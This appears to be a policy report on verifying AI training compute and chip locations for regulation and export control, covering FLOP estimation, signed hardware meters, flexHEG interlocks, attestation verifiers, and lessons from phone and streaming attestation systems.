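California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from their bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state has since created a voluntary auditing scheme but still doesn't require developers to be audited (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). That may change, as California published proposals in November that include independent monitors in AI labs (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Illinois already requires large developers to have an independent compliance audit every year. During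 that audit, the auditor could recalculate training compute or simply accept the developer's number.

### The formula and its least certain term

One of the two methods in the Commission's guidelines uses the same formula that Avellar and Grunewald propose for cloud customers:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the developer estimates that the chips averaged 40 percent of that speed.

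10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is three times the EU threshold but less than a third of California's. Utilization is the hardest term for outsiders to check, and each percentage point changes the total by about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Utilization | 10,000 H100s for 90 days | 30,000 H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.2 × 10²⁵ |
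| 45% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.04 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.15 × 10²⁶ |

To get the smaller cluster below the EU threshold, the developer would have to claim a utilization under 13 percent, which would look suspicious for a serious training run. The larger cluster is a harder case because its developer would be outside California's law at 40 percent utilization but covered at 45 percent, and an honest engineer could easily be wrong by that much.

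The Commission had to guess utilization in its own examples. One model's published description gave 370,000 hours on H100s but no utilization, so the Commission assumed 50 percent and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 30 percent, the result would have been about 4 × 10²³.

Using the wrong peak speed can also cause errors. An H100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit numbers, so a developer that trained in 8 bits but used the 16-bit peak and the same utilization percentage would report half the true total. The Commission's total counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers, unlike TPP, the export-control measure of capacity.

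The Commission's other method ignores the chips. For many large language models, training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text):

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 12.8 trillion tokens, would need about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as in the 10,000-chip example. An official could compare the two estimates. If the chips had done 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP but the estimate based on the model's size and training text was only half that, the developer would have to account for the rest. The approximation works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many newer models use only some of them.

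### How a signed meter would work

A meter inside the chip could count the operations, so nobody would have to estimate utilization. Current chips don't have one that a regulator could trust. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the H100 has no sealed usage log and that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

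The chip's existing attestation system could provide a starting point. One possible design has five parts.

1. The chip counts the matrix multiplications it performs, separately for each bit length, along with the time it is active. Monfared and colleagues cite studies in which matrix multiplication made up more than 90 percent of a language model's floating-point operations, so a meter that counted nothing else would still capture most of the work.
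2. The security processor inside the GPU reads the counters directly and signs the readings. If the driver or the server passed the readings to the security processor, the operator could change them before the signature.
3. Each entry contains a sequence number, the chip's running total since manufacture and a digest of the previous entry.
4. The verifier sends a nonce every day and expects a signed entry by a deadline.
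5. Each entry also contains a digest of the current allocation record, which links the work to an account.

If an operator deleted the entry for March 14, the entry for March 15 would contain the digest of a missing entry, and the sequence numbers would skip one. The operator could still withhold the latest entries, so the design needs a deadline. The running total must also be stored in memory that survives power loss and only allows increases. Otherwise, the operator could restore an earlier total after a week of unrecorded work.

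Broken chips and network failures would also leave gaps in the records. An official could assume that a chip ran at its peak during any gap unless the operator showed that it had been off. At the 16-bit peak, this would add about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for each week missing from an H100's records, or double that if the chip could have been working in 8 bits.

To get a total for a cluster, the register would subtract each chip's running total at the start of the rental from its total at the end, then add up the differences. If the invented company Alder ran its 512 H100s at 40 percent utilization, each chip would perform about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, and Alder's account would accumulate 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP in 30 days. At that rate, Alder would reach the EU threshold in about 19 months. The register would receive no information about Alder's data or model.

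A meter of this kind is one of four ways to measure a customer's work. They differ in how much they prove.

| Record | What it would prove | Accuracy | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation time | The most work the chips could have done | In the 10,000-chip example, 2.5 times the actual amount | None to the chips |
| Power | Whether the chips were busy | Rough, because different work can draw similar power | None to the chips, but trusted electricity meters |
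| Performance counters | How many operations the chips did | Potentially close, but untested in signed form | New firmware at least |
| Full workload accounting | Which operations the chips did, and on what data | Potentially very close, if a checker can repeat samples of the work | Trusted logging hardware, and a site where the checker can repeat the work |

Full accounting demands much more than the other three. In the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, a checker could repeat some of the recorded work in a facility that both sides trust. The facility would have to be secure enough to protect the developer's code and data, and two rival governments might struggle to agree on one.

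### A counter that follows the data

A cluster's total doesn't show how much of the work went into one model. A series of 2025 reports on Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or flexHEGs, describes a counter meant to measure this. A flexHEG is a secure processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure that monitors an AI chip and checks whether its work follows agreed rules. *Part II* of the series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes an "Interlock", a version of this processor that all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through.

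The counter starts with a power cycle that clears the chip's memory. The Interlock then generates a random session number, sets that session's count to zero, and counts the chip's operations as it works. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the Interlock attaches its list of every session that could have influenced the data, with the number of operations done in each. The receiving Interlock adds any new sessions to its own list, and for sessions already listed, it keeps the higher operation count.

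The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a list, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which correctly adds up to 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list of a million sources would take about 30 megabytes. They consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips usually exchange, though it would be a bigger burden for chips that send many short messages.

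A developer could try to cheat by importing the results of an earlier training run disguised as ordinary data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect samples of incoming data and certify a digest of it. The system could also impose a delay, accepting data only if its digest is several months old. Suppose it stopped every run at 10²⁶ FLOP and required a three-month wait before a new run could use the results. Petrie and Aarne estimate that reaching 10²⁷ would then take 10 restarts and at least 30 months. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter immediately, but the Interlock would record how much.

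The counter measures all work that could have influenced a result, which differs slightly from what developers must count under the law. If two projects in a cluster exchange data, each may include the other's operations in its total. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the counter may also omit work on messages a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. The Commission wants developers to include that work, so a developer that generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100.

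This design is still a sketch. Petrie and Aarne assume that the Interlock can already determine how many operations its chip has done, which is the problem the signed meter is supposed to solve. The design also requires an Interlock on every chip, since work done on older chips would enter the cluster as outside data.

### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues tried to learn whether a GPU is busy when neither the chip nor its server can be trusted. Their method sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. The puzzle should take longer if the GPU is also running an AI model.

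They tested four kinds of puzzle. The first searches for a number whose digest falls below a target, as in Bitcoin mining. The second is a long calculation whose steps the GPU must perform in order, and the third multiplies large matrices. The fourth tests the GPU's memory. The verifier fills much of it with random data and, at unpredictable times, requests a digest that depends on that data. An operator that had moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model would answer late.

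The memory test gave the clearest result. On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of test data, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory instead of the GPU's. Loading a 72-billion-parameter language model pushed some of the test data out of the GPU and noticeably slowed the answers. The other puzzles also took longer when a model was running. On an older GPU, the T4, a 9-gigabyte model delayed the digest search more than a 2-gigabyte model did.

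The three calculation puzzles used a lot of power. The digest search and the step-by-step calculation also noticeably slowed the customer's model. The memory test hardly affected power use or speed, but it took up 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory, which a customer training a large model would want to use.

The tests are better suited to checking that a chip is idle. In the earlier example of a site with 10,000 H100s, 760 working chips had no recorded tenant. An auditor could fill these chips' memory with test data and check whether the answers arrived on time. A chip that passed would have little memory left for a large model.

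A determined operator could probably still cheat. The method can identify a GPU's model but not the individual chip, so an idle H100 could solve the puzzles in place of a busy one. Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for a suspicious delay and report no rates of false alarms or missed cases. They also tested GPUs that were running finished models, not training new ones. The puzzles don't measure FLOP, so at best they could help check a usage record by showing that a chip was busy when its operator called it idle.

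### From computation to a training run

Even a perfectly accurate usage record would not show what the computation was for. Suppose the signed records for the 10,000 H100s in the example total 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer may have trained a 400-billion-parameter model on 12.8 trillion tokens. Or it may have used a finished model of that size to process 38 trillion tokens for its users, since running a model takes only about two operations per parameter per token.

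Petrie and Aarne describe a developer that says it uses 80 percent of its data center to serve users and 20 percent for training, when it is using all of it to train one model. The developer would report 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, which is below the EU threshold. The meter's total would be correct and consistent with the false claim.

Network connections could help distinguish training from serving users, because serving users doesn't require fast links among thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and outside links that are fast enough for text but too slow for the updates exchanged in training. At 40 percent utilization, one group of H100s could do only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days.

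That would make a secret training run much harder, but developers increasingly train models on text written by other models or by earlier versions of the same model. Groups with slow outside links could produce that text while appearing to serve users. Scher and Thiergart also expect methods of training across many sites to improve, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

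A chip's meter would also create a gap in the other direction by counting operations that the law leaves out. The Commission excludes evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments in generating training data whose results the developer discards. It also excludes calculations that a developer repeats to save memory. Running data forward through a model accounts for about two of the six operations in the training formula, so repeating that step in full would raise a meter's total by about a third. A developer could exploit these exclusions by describing useful work as a failed experiment. Taking digests of the model at random times during training would make this riskier, because an auditor could later ask for the matching files and an explanation of how one version led to the next.

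A meter would also miss work that a developer did before the rental began. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at one provider, then moves it to another and adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵, but neither provider's meters would show a figure above it. A signed certificate listing the earlier work could accompany the model, as Petrie and Aarne propose for data leaving a flexHEG cluster. Existing models have no such certificates, so officials would still need the developer's estimate for anything built on them.

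The legal rules also deliberately exclude some reused computation. When a developer trains a model on another model's answers (distillation), the Commission doesn't count the computation used to train the other model, so the developer can obtain a capable model with a much lower official total.

When a developer splits its work among providers, a shared register could add up usage by account and parent code. Suppose ten subsidiaries each used 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The register would show that their parent used 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but not whether they trained one large model or ten small ones. Heavy traffic between their chips might suggest a single model, but a developer could also train a single model in stages, with only one large transfer each time it moved to the next account.

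Because of these gaps, signed totals are most useful as an upper limit on training compute. If all of a company's registered chips had performed 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP since the company began, it couldn't have trained a model above the EU threshold on those chips alone. A total of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would justify asking the company what it had trained. The company would still have to report how much of the total went to each model and to other work, but its figures would need to add up to the metered total.

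### What present and future chips could sign

With current chips, a provider could sign a record of how long the chips were allocated and support it with repeated attestation. This would give an upper limit on training compute, which for the 10,000 H100s is 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at their peak 16-bit rate. A regulator could use that number unless the developer proved a lower one, which would give developers a reason to accept better meters. Avellar and Grunewald would have providers report each customer's total twice a year.

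An approved program in a protected virtual machine could go further and sign a utilization figure. The regulator would have to trust the GPU driver that supplied the figure, but attestation could confirm that the driver was an approved version. This would work for a single server, but the networking limits of confidential-computing mode would make it hard to do for large training runs, which are the ones closest to the legal thresholds.

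Counters that the chip itself signs would need new firmware from the manufacturer. Firmware is much quicker to deploy than new hardware, and secure boot would make it hard for an operator to install an altered version. Petrie and Aarne suggest that firmware could also require a chip to get regular authorization to keep working. A regulator could then withhold authorization from a chip that stopped sending usage records. But the counters would be only as secure as the existing chip, and outsiders would find it hard to inspect firmware on a proprietary processor.

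The Interlock needs new hardware. Petrie and Aarne think another company might be able to build it into a replacement network card for existing servers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one kind of flexHEG could be ready to add to existing chips in less than two years.

Building the technology into new chips would be more secure but would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too slow for the most advanced training. If manufacturers began in January 2027, chips without the technology would remain useful for such training until at least late 2030, and possibly until late 2034.

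## Who should run the verification service?

Signed records and location answers help a regulator only if someone checks them reliably. This work involves at least seven jobs that could be split among several organizations, although proposals often assign it to a single "verification service".

### Seven jobs

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) reference model for remote attestation, separates some of these jobs. The attester is the device that produces evidence. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to sign that evidence. A reference value provider publishes the measurements the device should have. The verifier compares the evidence with these values and issues a result, which a "relying party" uses to decide, for example, whether to grant access. The IETF published the model for information rather than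 as a formal standard, and it allows one organization to take several roles.

| Job | Role in the IETF model | Who does it now for Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying device keys | Endorser | Nvidia |
| Publishing approved firmware values | Reference value provider | Nvidia |
| Checking evidence | Verifier | Nvidia, or customers with a local verifier |
| Operating landmark servers | No separate role | Nvidia, for Fleet Intelligence |
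| Keeping the chip registry | No separate role | Nobody publicly |
| Holding customer identities | Outside the model | Providers, and BIS for some license applications |
| Deciding what follows from a failure | Relying party | Customers and providers, and BIS for export violations |

Customers can also check GPUs with services or tools from Intel or Google Cloud, but these still need Nvidia's approved values.

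In Intel's sample result for Blackwell GPUs, the certificates behind those values expire in October and December 2027. If Nvidia stopped renewing them, a strict verifier would start rejecting genuine chips within about a year. Intel also warns that Nvidia doesn't guarantee its attestation service will be available to users without an access key, so a regulator would want a contract.

The route a result takes also affects how easily a provider can hide failed checks. Birkholz and colleagues describe a "passport model", in which the device obtains a result from the verifier and presents it to others. A provider could then show a regulator only the passes. In their "background-check model", the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier, which returns the result directly. A regulator that sends its own nonces and receives results this way would at least notice when an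 answer was missing.

Whoever decides how to respond to a failed check needs to allow for false alarms. Alder's rental, for example, would need 1,280 checks a day. If one in 1,000 failed because of a bug, Alder would have a false failure on most days. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a single wrong signal can condemn hardware worth millions of dollars, and that AI supercomputers have almost no slack when parts fail. A key service that cut off access after one failed check could therefore seriously harm an honest customer. The verifier could report every failure, and a separate body could decide how many to tolerate and hear appeals.

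### The case for leaving it to the manufacturer

Nvidia already has most of the system running. When a measurement doesn't match, its engineers are best placed to tell tampering from a fault. An outside verifier would still have to trust Nvidia's certificates, and it would add another place where someone could steal data or make a mistake.

Sellers also have a reason to cooperate with Nvidia. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped win approval for sales in Malaysia. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia is also creating a chief compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board.

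The objection to Nvidia running the service is that it earns money from a chip whether or not a smuggler eventually gets it. The CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, as White House AI czar, saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". A compliance officer at Nvidia may reduce this problem, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether the company had reported every suspicious result.

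Nvidia also doesn't know where every chip should be, because many reach their users through resellers. It might correctly locate a chip in Kuala Lumpur without knowing that the chip was licensed for Bangkok. And if every manufacturer ran its own service, BIS would have to deal with separate systems for Nvidia, AMD and any other exporter.

### Five possible operators

No organization has yet run a complete service of this kind, so the following comparison is a matter of judgment.

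| Operator | Conflict of interest | Technical access | Security as a target | Cost | Continuity | Acceptance abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Profits from sales | Full | One break-in could expose keys and results | Low, since much exists | Good while the product matters to it | Poor in China |
| Provider | Checks itself and its customers | Controls the servers, but not the chips' keys | Many smaller targets | Repeated at each provider | Ends if the provider fails | Good at home |
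| Government agency | No sales income, but political pressure | Needs the designer's help | Attractive to foreign spies | Public budget | Depends on funding | Poor outside allied countries |
| Accredited private body | May depend on fees from those it checks | Needs the designer's help | Depends on the accreditor's standards | Fees | Others can replace it | Better if local firms qualify |
| International body | Rivalry among members | Needs the designer's and members' help | Attractive to every member's spies | High at first | Needs lasting agreement | Potentially the best |

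A cloud provider is the weakest choice for checking its own chips, though it has to supply the allocation records. The Trusted Computing Group notes that customers gain some protection when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate, because an attack is then less likely to involve both. Customers lose this protection when cloud companies make their own chips, as Google and Amazon do.

BIS has the legal power to punish violations but lacks staff. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* reports that the agency has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 checks on end users a year for all controlled goods. It also describes the agency's computer systems as outdated. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the agency's resources "extremely constrained". BIS could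 set the rules and investigate suspicious results, but it would struggle to keep hundreds of servers running around the clock.

Foreign owners may also object to a US agency as operator. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that if location checks became a condition of license exceptions, even research institutions in Europe or Asia could come within the "traceable reach" of US regulators. A company whose equipment was in the wrong place could lose its exception and might also become liable under General Prohibition 10, a US rule against dealing in goods after learning of an export violation. Because the rule also covers parties that only had reason to know of the violation, a failed check could create legal risk for a lender or repair company as well as for the chip's owner. These risks would remain if a private firm ran the servers for BIS, because they arise from the result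 of the check, whoever performs it.

An international body could give other governments a share in running the system. But its members would have to agree on who may see the results, and a manufacturer would have to support the system for as long as the chips were in use. An international body makes more sense for a treaty than for US export controls, whose rules the other members wouldn't have chosen.

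### A certified operator and private auditors

CSET recommended in September 2026 that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmark servers and the reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Separately, it would give a single entity the duty to report chips that are out of place, to make noncompliance less likely. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. It would know each chip's intended location and remain responsible for checking it even after several resales. The draft Chip Security Act instead puts the duty to report on the license holder, who may have sold the chip long ago.

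CSET would have companies start with their preferred methods, so that the industry could develop and test them and BIS could later require those that worked best. Nvidia's service could be one of these trials. BIS would need to compare the service's results with physical inspections during that period, or it would have little basis for choosing a different method.

Grunewald would require importers of certain goods to hire a private export auditor accredited by BIS. For AI chips, the auditor would verify the end user and check that nobody had diverted the chips, mainly through random site inspections. Applicants for accreditation could include accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV, and even manufacturers. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalize an auditor that didn't carry it out. It could require an audit as a condition of a license,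 or exempt exporters from needing a license if they used an auditor.

Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. That is 840 inspections a year, more than half the number BIS now makes for all goods. They would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 per chip. BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the program and 6 to 14 people to run it. Grunewald is highly uncertain about these staffing figures.

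The cost estimate comes to about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low if the auditor has to travel abroad and power on servers. That figure is also the low end of Avellar and Grunewald's range for running a landmark network. Delay-based checks did better on cost in CSET's simulations, so the two organizations may be assuming quite different inspection costs or smuggling patterns.

An importer would prefer a lenient auditor, and auditors would know this when competing for work. BIS could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself, or by sending a second auditor to repeat some inspections. BIS already relies on private firms for part of its work. A January 2026 rule on licenses for certain chip exports requires a qualified outside laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips match the license application (Federal Register, 2026). The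 laboratory only has to measure a chip's performance, which is much easier than finding out who is using it.

### Could a verifier switch chips off?

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking and claimed that American AI experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

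Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The following week, it said they had no kill switches either and that no one should require them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

The CAIS Action Fund replies that a chip that fails a location check would keep computing as before, and that the check wouldn't reveal the customer's data, model or calculations. The group also rejects a comparison with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. It adds that under the Chip Security Act, companies rather than the government would hold the location data unless there was a problem to report.

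That is a good answer about the check itself, because a landmark server can measure a delay without being able to control the chip. But it doesn't cover the firmware that would contain the check. Secure boot makes a chip accept only firmware signed by Nvidia, so Nvidia could later sign a version that also disables the chip, and a government might order it to. An owner could refuse the update, but the verifier might then remove the old version from its approved list.

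The 2024 IAPS report, which advocates location checks, suggests that regulators might in future lock or throttle chips in restricted places, once suitable mechanisms exist. The proposed 5G radio would make a chip stop computing when its lease ran out. A key service that withholds a customer's login also disables the rental in practice, even though the chip still works. A Chinese buyer therefore has reason to worry about remote control whether or not the H20 ever had a backdoor.

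American critics have made related objections. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* warns that tracking could create new security threats and leave law-abiding companies to deal with false alarms. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that a badly designed law could erode trust in American chips, and notes that the draft bill doesn't explain what happens if someone compromises the protected environment or fakes the signals. Shao (2026), in a law journal note, considers the bill well-intentioned but ambiguous, and fears it could harm the US chip industry without achieving its security aims.

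Giving the verification service no power over the chips could answer part of this concern. The operator of the landmark servers couldn't sign firmware, revoke certificates or cancel logins. It would send its results to a separate body, which would decide what to do and would have to give reasons and allow an appeal. Nvidia would keep the firmware key, so buyers who distrust Nvidia or the US government would still have reason to worry.

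### Designs that need less trust in the operator

Open code would let outsiders examine how the verifier reaches its results, but the operator could run a different program from the one published. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the source into an identical program and compare its digest with the one the service reports. Birkholz and colleagues also allow the relying party to demand attestation from the verifier, so BIS could check which program was running before accepting its results.

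*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation can't detect a backdoor in an approved program. It proposes that company staff, outside experts and the public review the code and sign certificates identifying the version they reviewed. It finds current practice uneven. Intel publishes the code of its TDX software with extensive documentation and reproducible builds, while AMD's published SEV firmware lacks even basic documentation. An audit of Amazon's Nitro system gave no technical guarantee that the audited designs matched the equipment in use. Even well-reviewed verifier code depends on the hardware it runs on and on the approved values that Nvidia supplies.

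A public log would stop an operator from quietly changing old results. The operator would add a digest of every signed result to a list that it can only extend. Independent monitors would keep copies of the log's signed summaries and compare them, so that the operator couldn't show BIS one history and the provider another. Certificate Transparency already does much the same for website certificates.

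If an operator passed a bad chip and logged the pass immediately, the log would preserve the false result. To make such lies easier to find, the operator could also log a digest of the chip's evidence and keep the evidence itself for later inspection. Another verifier could then recheck the signature, nonce and measurements. It couldn't repeat the location check from the stored evidence, because only the landmark server measured when the answer arrived.

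Requiring several verifiers to agree would make a corrupt operator less dangerous. If three organizations checked each chip and two had to pass it, one dishonest verifier could not approve a diverted chip or block an honest provider on its own. The service would also be more reliable than if all three had to agree. If each verifier worked 99 percent of the time and failed independently, all three would be available about 97 percent of the time, and at least two would be available about 99.97 percent of the time. Their failures would not be fully independent, however, because all three would query Nvidia's revocation service, and an outage there could stop them all at once.

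A simple majority is less suitable for landmark servers, because an operator can delay a chip's answers. Suppose the chip is in Shanghai and a corrupt server in Singapore reports a delay of 1 millisecond, which would put the chip within 100 km of Singapore. An honest server in Taipei receives the answer in 10 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 1,000 km of Taipei. Singapore is about 3,200 km from Taipei, so the two results contradict each other. But if the chip's operator delays its answers to Taipei by 25 milliseconds, the honest result shows only that the chip is within 3,500 km of Taipei, which is consistent with the false report. A pass should therefore require quick answers to at least two servers near the declared site, run by different organizations. The scheme would still fail if both organizations were corrupt.

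Keeping customer identities separate from chip records, for instance with pseudonymous account numbers, would limit what any one operator could leak or misuse. For the licenses it covers, BIS's January rule instead gives one agency information about both the chips and their users. Applicants must give BIS a list of remote end users that are in, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in, China, Russia and six other places. Separation protects customers from a careless or curious operator, but not from a government that can order both record holders to hand over their files.

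### Nvidia's root key

None of these designs protects against misuse of Nvidia's root key, on which every device certificate depends. Someone who controlled the key could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and issue a certificate identifying that computer as an H100. The computer could then answer every check from Singapore while the real chip was being used in Shanghai. Three honest verifiers with open code would all accept the computer as an H100, and the log would accurately record their results.

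Nvidia could make fake device certificates easier to detect by publicly logging every certificate when it manufactures the chip. An auditor could compare the number of certificates with production records, and a certificate that appeared years later would look suspicious.

Verifiers could also trust individual chips instead of everything Nvidia certifies. Birkholz and colleagues describe this arrangement, in which the verifier keeps its own list of accepted device keys. An inspector could visit a site, have each GPU sign a nonce while disconnected from outside networks, and add its key to the list. The verifier would then reject a newly invented key. This would take a lot of work, and it assumes that nobody kept a copy of the private key when the chip was made.

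A second organization could also sign each device key, so that Nvidia's signature alone wouldn't be enough. Phillip Hallam-Baker, an internet security specialist, similarly suggested on an IETF mailing list in 2013 that the internet's address system require signatures from three out of five trusted national laboratories instead of relying on a single root key. Laboratories signing chip keys would need access to the production line, or they would only be confirming Nvidia's own list. A hardware fingerprint like the one Tee and Happel propose would remove the need for a device key, if it worked beyond small tests.

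The chip's design would still have to be taken on trust. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* finds no scalable way to verify that hardware matches a published design with as much certainty as reproducible builds provide when checking software against its source code. Inspectors can examine random samples, and Apple takes high-resolution images while servers for its private cloud service are being made, but both checks could miss a hidden circuit. BIS can accept this risk more easily than China, because Nvidia is subject to US law and BIS can investigate it. For a treaty, China would probably want its own inspectors to take chips apart.

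## What do phone and media-protection systems show?

Phone makers and streaming services have combined device attestation with customer accounts for years. App developers use attestation to tell a real phone from a program imitating one, and video services use it to decide which devices may play films in high definition. These systems run on billions of devices, so their faults have had more opportunity to appear than those of attested data-center chips.

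### Android and Play Integrity

An Android phone can prove that its secure hardware holds a particular signing key. An app collects the key's certificates and sends them to a server, which checks the certificate chain back to Google's root and looks for revoked certificates, much as a verifier does for an Nvidia GPU. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers not to run these checks on the phone, because an attacker who controls the phone could alter the result. The certificates also record whether the phone started with an approved operating system.

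Developers can leave most of this to Google's Play Integrity service. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes roughly the following steps.

1. When a user does something worth protecting, such as sending money, the app computes a digest of the request.
2. The app sends the digest to Google and asks for a verdict.
3. Google evaluates evidence from the phone and returns a signed verdict on the phone, the app and the account, together with the digest.
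4. The developer's server checks that the digest matches the request and decides whether to allow it.

The digest stops anyone from reusing the verdict on one payment to approve another. The nonce tied to the allocation record prevented the same kind of reuse in the Alder example.

Google's *Integrity verdicts* describes three labels a phone can earn. The basic label requires little more than a physical Android device, and the operating system can be altered. The middle label requires a certified phone with an approved system. On recent versions of Android, the strong label also requires security updates from the past year.

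The only account information in the verdict is whether the user got the app from Google Play. It doesn't include the user's name, so a bank has to check its customers' documents itself and record which phone belongs to which customer.

According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, each developer, rather than Google, decides what to do when someone fails the check. The developer might ask for extra proof of identity or refuse the request.

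### Apple's App Attest

Apple leaves more of the verifier's work to the developer. According to Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), the app first has the device create a key pair in its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that holds the private key. The developer's server sends a challenge, which serves as a nonce. The device sends Apple data about its hardware, and Apple checks the data and returns an attestation.

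The developer's server then checks Apple's certificates, the challenge and the app's identity. If they are all correct, it stores the public key with the user's account. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* advises developers to check that no other user has the same key. From then on, the app signs its requests with the matching private key and doesn't need to contact Apple. Each signature includes a counter that must keep rising, so the server can reject a copied request.

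On an iPhone, App Attest shows that the hardware and the app are genuine but not that the operating system is unaltered, according to *I-HITL* (2026). Apple extended the service this year to Macs, where developers can also check that the operating system's main protections were on.

If a check fails, Apple advises developers to limit what the user can do and watch the account more closely. It warns against blocking people without a broader assessment, since someone who has only reinstalled the app will also have a new key.

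### Widevine and video quality

Widevine, which Google owns, protects films and television programs. A streaming service sends encrypted video and gives the decryption key only to devices it accepts. Devices at Widevine's highest security level, L1, decrypt video inside secure hardware, while those at L3 use ordinary software, which is easier to attack.

To play a film, a device sends a license request to the streaming service, never directly to Google's license service. The streaming service checks the request and adds its own rules. It then forwards the request to a license server, which is run either by Google or by the streaming service with Google's software. Google says the resulting license is specific to the requesting device.

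Netflix plays high-definition video only on Android devices with L1. A subscriber with an L3 phone pays the same price but gets standard definition.

| | Play Integrity | App Attest | Widevine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device proves | A genuine phone, an approved system and an unmodified app | Genuine Apple hardware and an unmodified app | How well it protects decryption keys |
| How it is joined to an account | The developer matches the verdict to a logged-in user | The developer stores the key with the user's account | The streaming service adds its rules to the license request |
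| Who runs the verifier | Google | Apple, then the developer | Google or the streaming service |
| What follows from failure | The developer decides | The developer decides | Lower quality or no video |

Widevine's arrangement resembles the key service in the Alder example. But in all three systems, the account holder can hand the device to someone else and the checks will still pass.

### Reach and measured effect

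Widevine's *Overview of Technology* reports 5 billion devices and 82 billion licenses a quarter, or about 900 million a day. Checking a million GPUs 20 times a day would take only 20 million daily checks, so request volume shouldn't be an obstacle to attesting data-center chips.

There is much less evidence that attestation reduces abuse. Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* says that apps using its integrity features have 80 percent less unauthorized use on average than other apps. It names Uber, TikTok and Stripe as users but doesn't define unauthorized use or explain how Google made the comparison. Companies that adopt these features probably also spend more on other defenses, so the features may account for only part of the difference.

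Patat, Sabt and Fouque studied ten video streaming apps in 2021 and obtained unprotected content from six, including Netflix (*WideLeak*). One decrypted copy of a film can serve any number of viewers, so a single weak device can defeat the protection on all the others. A diverted chip does less damage because it supplies only its own computing power, but a model trained on diverted chips can spread as easily as a film.

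### Leaked keys and honest owners

Starting with Android 8, phone makers had to install an attestation key from Google on each device at the factory. Google (2019) calls these batch keys because many phones share each one. If every phone had its own key, apps could use it to track the owner. Android's compatibility rules suggest sharing each key among at least 100,000 phones.

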